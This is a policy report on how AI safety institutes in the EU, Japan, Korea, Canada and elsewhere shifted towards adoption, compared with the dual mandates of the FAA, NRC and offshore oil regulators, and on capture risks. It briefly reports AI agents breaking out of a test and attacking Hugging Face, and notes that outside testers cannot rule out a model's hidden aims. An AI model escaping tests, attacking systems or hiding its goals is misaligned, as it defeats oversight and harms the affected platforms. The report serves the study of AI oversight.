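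The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 if the system is part of a product such as a toy or a medical device. Legislators also took machinery out of the act's direct scope and allowed the Commission to limit the act where other product laws contain similar requirements.

However, the EU's digital omnibus left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. It also gave the office sole charge of most AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The omnibus banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

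The changes therefore delayed protection against everyday harms such as bias but did not delay the work on catastrophic risks. This resembles what happened in Britain and the US, but EU legislators set a date for the delayed rules and would have to pass another law to change it again.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that blamed the act's slow start on tight budgets, too few staff and worries about competitiveness. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Part of the problem is the act itself, which generally exempts testing before release. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it was therefore unclear whether the act applied.

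Even so, the office's safety work is growing. The office has the legal powers it was promised, and its main weakness is that it may have too few experts to use them. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Japan's institute and the push for adoption

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) traces the institute's founding in February 2024 to the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on generative AI that Japan began as G7 chair in 2023. The government put the institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, whose work ranges from cybersecurity to examinations for IT specialists. The institute publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and an annual report on its field, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It can't fine companies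 or approve products.

Japan's institute began very small. In a comparison with the British and American bodies, Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, some of them shared with other organisations, and ¥380 million from a supplementary budget. It put the UK institute's initial £100 million at about ¥20 billion, more than fifty times as much, although an initial fund and a supplementary budget aren't quite comparable. The Cabinet Office wanted a stronger institute so that Japan could lead in shaping international rules.

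In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. The law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, but set no fines for companies. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that October, told the headquarters that AI "will dictate our national power" and called for a "counteroffensive", according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). Her government planned to spend more than ¥1 trillion on AI.

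The safety institute gained from this push. In the first national AI plan, adopted in December 2025, the cabinet promised it more staff to ease public concern about AI (Adnkronos, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, 2025). A draft had proposed doubling its staff (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, 2025). Takaichi later spoke of about 200 people, roughly the size of the UK institute, with a focus on security and evaluation. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes the institute as part of an "adoption-first" approach, in which technical testing makes people willing to use AI and the government avoids bans.

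A government's reasons for funding a safety body are a poor guide to which risks its staff examine. Japan's Cabinet Office funds the country's AI safety institute to write safety guides for AI agents and develop benchmarks, with the stated aim of raising private investment in AI. The proposed benchmarks cover jailbreaks, robots, agents, false information and data leaks. They also cover bias, which Peter Kyle removed from the UK institute's remit.

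Japan revised its AI Basic Plan after about six months. In the draft revision, the government stressed AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). In the final version, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) warned that the country had fallen further behind others in AI use and private investment. It listed the means to control and manage AI among the capabilities Japan needed, along with computing power, electricity and skilled people. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) put faster deployment first.

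Takaichi's government has redirected Japan's AI Safety Institute towards security and adoption more than it has narrowed the institute's work. The institute still has its original name and a broad set of tests. If most of the new staff turn out to be security specialists, the evidence of mission drift will be stronger.

### Korea and Canada

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. This puts the testers at some distance from ministers, but they share the laboratory with researchers who are trying to advance AI.

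South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, both supports and regulates the AI industry. Unlike the British and American bodies, the Korean institute has a basis in legislation. The act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year.

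The act also requires more proof than outside testers can easily provide. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares laws and guidelines with the access that independent testers normally get. It concludes that testers could only partly check the claims behind Korea's act and the EU's rules for the most advanced models. Although a tester who can only question a model from outside can show that it has a dangerous ability, they can't rule out a hidden aim.

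Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency in June 2025, wants Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. That gives officials a reason to be lenient with the industry. The act is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether this will weaken the institute's tests.

In its 2024 budget, Canada promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years, about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing power. The institute opened in November 2024 under the federal industry department, so here too the same ministry was responsible for both AI promotion and AI safety.

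Mark Carney's government, which took office in 2025, moved further towards AI adoption. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on ensuring the economy benefited. Canada's institute kept the word "safety" in its name. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argued in July 2026 for publishing as much about evaluations as possible and withholding only sensitive material, such as test data on weapons. A month earlier, White House officials had told the US center to pause its reports on AI models.

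Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter asked the EU to support it. A government can favour AI adoption at home and still want international safety rules, partly because they would also apply to its competitors.

### France, Australia and three other cases

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle renamed the UK institute, so it was not copying the new UK name. The French institute brings together existing public bodies under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. The word "security" in its name is weaker evidence of a national security focus than it would be in English, because the French *sécurité* also covers things like road safety.

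In November 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding, using the word "safety" after the British and American governments had both dropped it from their institutes' names. Within days, the government published a national plan that relied mainly on existing laws and dropped earlier proposals for compulsory safeguards. Supporters have also made an economic case for the institute. QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), a reposted opinion piece, called for up to A$100 million a year so that Australia could lead a fast-growing industry while managing the risks.

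Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already had a wider remit, as its AI safety institute. Seth and Sankarapu rate the country's testing framework, AI Verify, as the best match between what a government asks for and what testers can check, though it can't rule out deception. The institute's contribution to the July 2026 papers dealt with how to test a complete product instead of the model alone. Its wider remit does not seem to have kept it from technical safety work.

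India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and later issued voluntary guidelines. China's closest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025 and has both safety and development in its name. Neither country belongs to the international network of these bodies, so we can learn little about either from changes in the network.

### The international network loses "safety"

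The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) agreed on a mission statement when the US convened the network in November 2024. They described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety and suggest ways to reduce harm. They planned to share research, test models together, agree on how to interpret results and help countries with less expertise.

Thirteen months after launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It used the word "safety" only in the network's old name, and quoted AI minister Kanishka Narayan on trust as the foundation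 of progress. The UK became the network's coordinator.

The new name fits what members now discuss. At their meeting in San Diego they agreed that a test needs a clear objective, a method others can repeat and an estimate of its uncertainty. They did not agree on whether evaluators should use risk models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A risk model explains how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. For example, if a test shows only that an AI model can write convincing fraudulent emails, a risk model would set out who might send them and what else a fraudster would need.

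Leaving this open is reasonable because many useful tests, such as those on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. But reducing harm was part of the network's founding purpose, and members can now follow the guidance without pursuing that purpose.

The network's members have continued to work together. In Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first best-practice guide, written for outside organisations that test AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, comparing results fairly, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. The French institute added advice for testers with little time or money, who should first work out which decision a test will inform. Members planned to turn next to AI agents. These are modest products, but regulators need them because two countries can't compare their findings if one of them tested a model carelessly.

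The US remains a member, and the guide builds on a NIST publication. But the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, and Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", as Uuk recounts. Belonging to a network that deals only with measurement doesn't conflict with this position. Members may have chosen the narrower name partly to keep the US in, though none has said so publicly.

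### From "Safety" to "Impact"

France and India each had their own reasons for dropping "Safety" from the titles of the AI summits they hosted, in Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment to France, and the Indian government wanted AI to benefit developing countries. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and neither the US nor Britain signed the final declaration.

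Governments kept making rules while the titles of their safety bodies changed. Seth and Sankarapu count at least thirteen jurisdictions that adopted or strengthened seventeen laws, guidelines or similar measures between 2019 and early 2026.

Public emphasis on catastrophic risk, which had faded under the newer summit titles, began to return after the AI incidents of summer 2026. By October, twenty other countries had signed an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU supported it. The summit titles therefore reflect which themes were popular among diplomats up to the Delhi summit, but they don't reliably predict what governments will want next.

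### The bodies compared

| Body and founding date | Founding purpose and parent | Powers over companies | Money or staff | Changes in 2025–26 | Direction of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, January 2024 | Enforce the AI Act and promote European AI; Commission's digital department | Can demand documents, test models and restrict sales; the Commission can fine | Over 140 staff, more than 40 on AI safety | Enforcement began; EU delayed high-risk rules | More work on frontier risks; later protection against bias |
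| Japan AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Assess AI safety; IT promotion agency | None | 31 staff, some shared; target of about 200 | Promotion law; two national plans | Growing, with more emphasis on security and adoption |
| Korea AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Study and test AI risks; state laboratory | None of its own | State research funding | AI Basic Act took effect | Too early to tell |
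| Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Research on AI risks; industry department | None | C$50 million over five years | New government favoured adoption | No clear retreat from safety |
| France's INESIA, January 2025 | Evaluation and security; defence secretariat and economy ministry | None | Draws on existing public bodies | Founded with "security" in its name | No earlier remit to drift from |
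| Australian AI Safety Institute, November 2025 | Assess AI risks; industry department | None | A$29.9 million | Founded as ministers dropped compulsory safeguards | Too early to tell |
| International network, November 2024 | Cooperation on AI safety; no parent | None | Members' own resources | New name; Britain became coordinator | Narrowed to the science of measurement |

### Imitation, competition or domestic politics

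Much of the evidence is against the idea that governments were copying Britain and America. Copied changes would have come after February or June 2025 and used similar language, but the EU's duty to support competitiveness and Japan's choice of a promotion agency both date from early 2024. France had already chosen "security" when Kyle did, and he had dropped "safety" by the time Australia chose it.

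Imitation is more plausible for the network and Japan. The network dropped "safety" from its name six months after the second of its two leading members had done so, and one of those members became its coordinator. Japanese officials compared their institute with the British and American ones, and their prime minister then proposed a body as large as the British one, with a focus on security. But Japan mainly copied the UK institute's size, and a larger staff has more room for safety work.

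Economic competition explains more of the pattern. Draghi's report came before the omnibus, Japan's plan starts from a gap in investment, and Canada's minister made growth a priority. Seth and Sankarapu describe three uncoordinated pressures: to release AI quickly, to compete as a nation, and to rely on the easiest tests to run. All three favour quick checks over deeper ones. Seth and Sankarapu offer this as a reason to expect the trend to continue, and do not claim to have proved its cause.

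This pressure has so far affected laws and speeches more than the testers' work. The EU postponed rules and Australia dropped proposed ones, while the EU's safety unit prepared to hire and Japan's institute took on new benchmarks. Cutting a small team of testers would do little for growth, and ministers can cite its work as a reason for the public to trust AI. Companies have more reason to lobby against binding rules, which cost them money.

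Domestic politics affected the timing. Canada's shift followed a change of prime minister, and Takaichi gave Japan's plans a more nationalistic tone within weeks of taking office. But elections can't explain why governments with different politics all paid more attention to cyberattacks in 2026. Mythos, a model with new hacking abilities, is a better explanation. Japanese officials had it in mind when they revised their plan, and concern about it led a Polish member of the European Parliament to ask how many experts the AI Office had. It would have pushed testers towards security work even if Kyle had never renamed the UK institute.

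## What happens when one agency must both promote and police an industry

Britain, Canada and the EU have each put the people who test AI models in the same department as people who promote AI. Governments tried similar arrangements long ago with aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil. Some went further and gave a single agency a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an industry and to keep it safe. Critics usually say such an agency is too lenient with the companies it regulates. Economists have shown that this can happen even if everyone in the agency is honest and hard-working, because their superiors can see a new airline route but can't see a prevented crash.

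### Why effort moves to the visible task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on things the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed salary can therefore serve pupils better than a bonus, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

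Leaving out errors of measurement, the best reward for each unit of the measured task is:

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work, and it depends on how the employee's cost of effort rises. Suppose an extra hour on test skills is worth 10, an hour on curiosity is worth 8, and each extra hour on test skills takes half an hour from curiosity. The best reward is then 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If an hour on curiosity is worth 20 instead, the best reward is zero.

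An employer who wants more effort on a task that is hard to measure has to reward the measurable task less, or divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that employers should give the most measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for measurable work don't distract anyone from the rest. In government, this is an argument for separating promoters from safety inspectors. In their model, strong rewards for one task can draw even people who willingly do some unrewarded work, as many inspectors do, away from that work.

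A simpler calculation, offered as an illustration and not taken from the paper, shows how large the effect can be. An agency divides 100 units of effort between promotion, *p*, and safety, *s*, to get as much credit as possible from politicians and the public. Its total credit is *a*·√*p* + *b*·√*s*, where *a* and *b* are the weights that outsiders give to promotion and safety. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort earns less credit than the one before. Total credit is highest when the last unit of effort earns the same credit in both tasks, which happens when *s* ÷ *p* = (*b* ÷ *a*)².

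| Weight on safety compared with promotion | Effort on promotion | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 |
| Three quarters | 64 | 36 |
| Half | 80 | 20 |
| A quarter | 94 | 6 |

Outsiders may care about safety as much as growth but notice only half of the safety work, because a day with an averted accident looks like any other day. The agency then puts 20 units of effort into safety instead of 50. After a crash, outsiders notice safety again and the agency shifts effort back to it, at least for a while.

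Splitting the agency in two helps only if someone protects the safety body's budget. If the legislature also noticed only half of the safety work, it would give the promotion body 80 units and the safety body 20, the same split as before.

### How Congress gave the FAA two duties and half removed one

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots in the US and runs air traffic control. The 1958 law that created it required the agency to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted "its development and safety", and to promote, encourage and develop civil aviation. These aims supported each other at first, since people who thought flying was unsafe would not buy tickets. They conflicted when a precaution was expensive and passengers couldn't see the danger.

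In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A contractor had loaded badly packed oxygen generators into the cargo hold. Investigators blamed the airline, the contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in holds of that kind. According to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, critics said the agency had allowed cost-cutting to affect safety, and some legal scholars thought its two duties were incompatible. Within weeks, the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked for a law giving the FAA one primary mission, "safety and only safety".

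That October the U.S. Congress passed a section headed "Elimination of Dual Mandate". The heading promised more than the section did.

| Part of the law | Before | After October 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | None stated | Safety and security |
| Purpose of regulating air commerce | To promote its development and safety | To promote its safety |
| Civil aviation | "Promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | Encouraging and developing it, including new technology |
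| The administrator's duty | Encourage civil aviation and air commerce | Encourage civil aviation and the safety of air commerce |

The House had voted to remove the promotional language from the administrator's duty too. The Senate wanted only to add safety to it, and the negotiators chose the Senate's version. In their report on the final text, they wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and that they wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. A senator who had helped to write the bill told colleagues that it would settle the agency's mission "once and for all".

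The negotiators' description was more accurate. In December 2025, the U.S. Code section titled *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still required the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation.

### From "customers" to the 737 MAX

In 2003 the FAA began calling the companies it regulated its customers. Its fact sheet promised that these companies could ask for a review of any inspector's decision "without fear of retribution", and said the agency would display the names and phone numbers they needed (FAA, 2003). Managers also received training in applying the rules consistently. Much of this was reasonable, because an airline shouldn't face different rules in Dallas and Denver. But it gave airlines a new way to complain about strict inspectors without giving passengers a way to complain about lenient ones. The FAA also boasted of a nine-point rise in a national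 index of customer satisfaction, though it had no comparable number for the crashes its inspectors had prevented.

In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown dozens of aircraft without mandatory inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying. Inspectors told a House committee the next year that a customer initiative had encouraged them to think of airlines as customers, according to The Washington Times (2008). In some cases, they said, managers had accepted airlines' reports of their own faults instead of ordering new inspections. One of the inspectors, Bobby Boutris, received an anonymous death threat before testifying.

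The Department of Transportation's inspector general found evidence to support the whistleblowers. In *Safety Challenges*, its 2008 testimony, the office reported that the FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for carrying out safety orders since 1999. When Southwest made its disclosure, inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections for at least five years. One of the whistleblowers had first raised concerns in 2003.

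A new FAA administrator, Randy Babbitt, later replaced the word "customer" with "stakeholder" and set up an office for whistleblowers' complaints. He also announced that an internal audit had found airlines complying with 98 percent of required repairs and other safety orders, according to AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'*. Southwest's lapses were therefore probably not typical of airlines, though the figure reveals little about how supervisors treated inspectors who found violations of the other 2 percent.

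The FAA also relied on manufacturers to certify aircraft. It had long allowed some of their employees to check on its behalf that designs met the rules, and in 2005 it let approved companies choose these employees themselves. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which included software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

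After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. That decision is harder to excuse than missing the flaw during certification, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had sometimes not told the agency about possible safety problems. In a separate survey, FAA staff said they believed management cared more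 about helping the industry achieve its goals. The investigators also blamed engineering failures and deception by Boeing (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020).

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but reformed it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and give these employees access to FAA advisers. Companies may not interfere with these employees' work, and manufacturers must disclose more about critical systems. The law did not change the FAA's duty to encourage civil aviation.

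Boeing's problems continued after the new law. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA limited production to 38 of the jets a month. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of violations. One allegation was that a Boeing employee, trying to meet a delivery schedule, had pressed a colleague with delegated powers to approve an aircraft that the colleague thought broke the rules. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final checks on new planes, and in October it raised the production limit to 42. The agency still relies on delegation while punishing abuses of it.

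### Did the legal duty cause the failures?

The worst disaster came 22 years after Congress claimed to have eliminated the FAA's dual mandate. But Congress had kept much of the law's wording and had said that the agency need not change how it worked. The case therefore shows that putting safety first in a list of aims does little if the staff, their managers and their rewards stay the same. Because Congress didn't remove promotion completely, the case can't show whether doing so would have made a difference.

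Several causes of the 737 MAX crashes could also have affected an agency with no duty to promote the industry. Boeing withheld information, and the FAA had too few specialists to examine every system. Members of Congress had pressed the agency for years to delegate more and certify faster. A regulator responsible only for safety, with the same budget and the same legislators, would have been just as tempted to trust the manufacturer.

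The customer initiative is better evidence that a promotional outlook mattered, because FAA leaders chose that language themselves, seven years after the law made safety the top priority. Inspectors said it affected their work, and the staff survey suggests that the attitude persisted after Babbitt changed the vocabulary. Habits like these can outlast the law that encouraged them, so it is hard to say how much that law is to blame.

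A serious argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than any visiting official, and that the FAA would need to hire thousands more people to repeat their work. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary after the crashes supported the system in January 2020. A similar argument applies to working with airlines, whose reports of near misses reveal dangers before anyone dies. The 1996 law lets the FAA keep safety information secret if a company volunteered it and publishing it would discourage others from doing the same.

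The safety record partly supports this defence. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal passenger crash, which would have been unlikely if the FAA had routinely sacrificed safety to please the industry. The run ended when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators blamed the FAA for, among other things, placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach. That was a mistake in managing the airspace and had little to do with delegation, so the record is best read as a success for the whole system of rules, training and accident investigation. It doesn't show that managers were right to overrule the experts who worried about the MAX.

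### Splitting the nuclear agency

Congress dealt with nuclear power more drastically. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to decide whether those reactors were safe. By the early 1970s some of its own researchers were complaining that managers played down doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

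The NRC inherited many of the old commission's staff and rules. In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator more than four years after the split.

Later critics complained of the opposite problem, that the NRC made reactors slow and expensive to license while Americans burned coal and breathed the smoke. In the earlier calculation, the weight on promotion was close to zero, because the NRC's staff got the blame for any accident and no credit for electricity. An agency in that position may put too much effort into small risks. However, regulation was only one reason companies stopped ordering reactors. Construction costs had also risen, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

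Congress accepted part of this criticism in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. Licensing now had to be efficient and could not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a statement that kept the protection of health and safety but added "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology.

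President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation. The executive order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

The NRC still doesn't build or fund reactors, so the government has not recreated the Atomic Energy Commission. Faster decisions can also improve safety if new designs replace worse ones. But the officials who judge reactors must once again think about how many the country will get. Separating the agencies in 1974 removed a conflict inside one organisation, but a later Congress and president gave the NRC some of the old goal of promoting nuclear power.

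### Splitting the offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, policed their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the service because its three missions conflicted. By October 2011 three separate bodies had taken over its work.

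Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested that diagnosis and found it wrong about revenue. The revenue collectors worked mainly in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had different training and computer systems from the regulators. The department had separated the two groups in 1982, after the collectors' predecessors at the US Geological Survey neglected royalties in favour of science, which cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. If anything, the two groups talked too little, and the regulators failed to pass on revised production figures that the auditors needed.

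Leasing and safety were much closer together, in a single division. This was also deliberate, because two separate agencies had done these jobs badly before 1982. Carrigan accepts that the division emphasised drilling more from the mid-1990s, but attributes this to politicians. In the service's first 13 years, its staff testified at more than 20 congressional hearings where regulation was a main subject, but at only one in the next 15 years. Congress cut royalties on deep-water oil in 1995, and in 2006 it told the service to try to lease almost six million more acres within a year. Public opinion had also moved towards economic growth and away from environmental protection.

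If Carrigan is right, a separate safety agency would have received little attention or money from the same Congress. The evidence on revenue is convincing, but the evidence on leasing is less so, because political pressure and a dual mandate can reinforce each other. Carrigan suggests that politicians may find an agency with several purposes easier to steer. They can ask it to emphasise one duty over another, which attracts less notice than cutting the budget of a body whose only job is safety.

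### What studies of many agencies have found

Three famous disasters are a poor sample because they leave out the agencies that manage two jobs well, which don't draw hearings. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argued that federal agencies underperform on a goal when it is hard to measure and also conflicts with a more measurable one. A forestry agency, for example, can count the timber it sells more easily than the species it protects, but this does harm only where the two goals compete for the same land. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) noted that finding a remedy is especially hard for agencies that manage land.

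Carrigan looked for a general pattern in the White House budget office's ratings of 1,062 government programmes, produced between 2002 and 2008. Part of each rating measured how far a programme had achieved its goals, from 0 to 100. Carrigan combined the ratings into scores for 144 agencies.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does nothing else | 11 | 63.3 |
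| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major function | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the others after Carrigan controlled for their funding and political leanings. Most other combinations of programmes did not clearly lower scores, so having several functions does not by itself explain the gap.

More surprisingly, regulation scored about the same as other work within the mixed agencies, averaging 49.0 against 48.2. It should have scored worse if managers had sacrificed it to their other work. Carrigan's explanation is that combining the functions makes priorities less clear to everyone. Staff surveys weakly support this. In the mixed agencies, 29 percent of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent in each of the other groups.

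These results weaken the claim that promotion usually defeats safety, but they don't refute it. The other functions included much besides promotion, such as research and collecting money. The ratings also covered only goals that officials had agreed to write down, so an inspector who stopped looking for an unlisted danger would not have lowered any score. The raters worked for a Republican president and tended to give higher marks to more conservative agencies, although Carrigan adjusted for this.

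In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting attitudes towards the same people or companies. This explanation fits the FAA better than overwork does. Running air traffic control doesn't require officials to be friendly to Boeing, but encouraging Boeing's business conflicts with certifying its aircraft.

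Even so, Carrigan (2017) disputes that competing missions explain the regulatory failures behind the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Some tasks serve different goals but depend on the same information. After the financial crisis, officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that supervising banks helped them set interest rates. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own head.

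Carrigan's mathematical model gives another reason to keep some jobs in one agency. If events make one goal harder and the other easier, a single agency can move staff to where they are needed, while two separate agencies must wait for a politician to notice the problem. But confusion about priorities also does the most damage in this situation, so the model doesn't support combining agencies in general. It implies that governments should consider how much the tasks depend on each other before splitting them. Governments can also keep conflicting tasks in separate divisions of one agency, as the Minerals Management Service did with revenue and safety.

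### Which lessons carry over to AI

The histories of the FAA and the NRC apply most directly to the EU AI Office, which can restrict sales and must also support European competitiveness. Most other AI safety bodies can only test, advise and publish.

The problem of visibility applies to all of them. Ministers can count new data centres and firms that adopt AI, but nobody can count the accidents that a warning prevented. Unlike aviation inspectors, AI testers can produce striking results before anyone is hurt. A report that a model has broken into a simulated company network draws attention to safety work, but only if people can read it. So when White House officials told the US center to pause its reports on AI models, they also reduced the public credit its staff could earn for finding faults in those models, which lowers *b* in the simple calculation.

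Carrigan's finding about conflicting attitudes is useful for assessing the jobs that the US and UK bodies give their staff. The US center has to look for weaknesses in American companies' models and also defend those companies against "burdensome" foreign rules. The UK institute is in the same department as people who promote AI, but they work in separate teams, which is closer to how the oil agency kept revenue and safety apart. That protection would weaken if one manager set both teams' priorities or moved money between them.

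Aviation also has outside scrutiny that AI lacks. Independent investigators examine every major crash and can blame the FAA publicly, as they did after ValuJet and after the collision over Washington. If an AI institute let a key test lapse for five years, as the FAA did with inspections at Southwest, there might be no accident to reveal the lapse and no independent body responsible for finding it.

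Companies also have less reason to press an AI institute for quick approval, since they can release a model without it. But where access is voluntary, they can refuse to give it to testers, while a manufacturer that wants to sell an aircraft must give the FAA access.

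## How dependence on AI companies can bend a safety body

The government bodies that test AI in Britain and the US need AI companies' cooperation, and wanting to keep it could make them lenient even if no government changes their remit.

### What testers need and what they could lose

A public body can test a model that is already on sale, but it learns less that way. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the UK institute ran its July 2026 cyber tests on models with their misuse filters switched off, to measure the most that the models could do. Customers can't buy these versions. Without them, testers often couldn't tell whether a model had refused to write an attack or couldn't write one. Testers limited to models on sale would also have to start after release, when a fix comes late.

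Testers also need technical help from a company's engineers, who know how to get the best performance out of a model. Without that knowledge, outsiders may underestimate what the model can do. A company that regretted cooperating could hinder testing without openly refusing to help. It could send a model three days before launch, or take a week to answer a question, and blame the rush. Testers would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

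An invented example shows how this could change what an honest institute publishes. Suppose its staff find a flaw, and publishing it is worth 10 points to the public, while future access to the company's models is worth 100. If publishing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 5 points and the staff publish, but if it adds 15, the expected loss is 15 points and they don't.

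If the staff can report the flaw to the company privately and the company fixes it, the public gets 8 of the 10 points. Publishing would add only 2, so even the smaller risk, with its loss of 5, is enough to stop the staff from publishing. Nobody has threatened them, and each decision looks sensible. But after fifty such decisions, the public knows very little about how often models fail or which companies make the most mistakes.

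### Three accounts of capture, and a standard of proof

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often want regulation because the state can protect them from competitors. He noted that the American airline regulator had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Politicians supply this protection in return for votes and money, while each passenger loses too little to organise against it.

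An AI safety institute has less to offer companies than a regulator that can keep competitors out or set prices, but companies can still benefit from its reputation. When Anthropic defended the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it cited its work with the US government and the UK institute. The UK institute had tried to limit this benefit from the start by refusing to declare any system safe.

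The sociologist Philip Selznick described a different route in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that built dams and promoted development in a poor region, needed local support to survive. It handed much of its farm programme to agricultural colleges with close ties to the better-off farmers. The authority gained allies, but it ended up opposing another federal agency that was trying to help poor farmers. Selznick used the term co-optation for cases where an organisation brings in outsiders who could threaten it and they then change what it does. An AI institute would risk something similar if it let companies help choose its tests in return for access.

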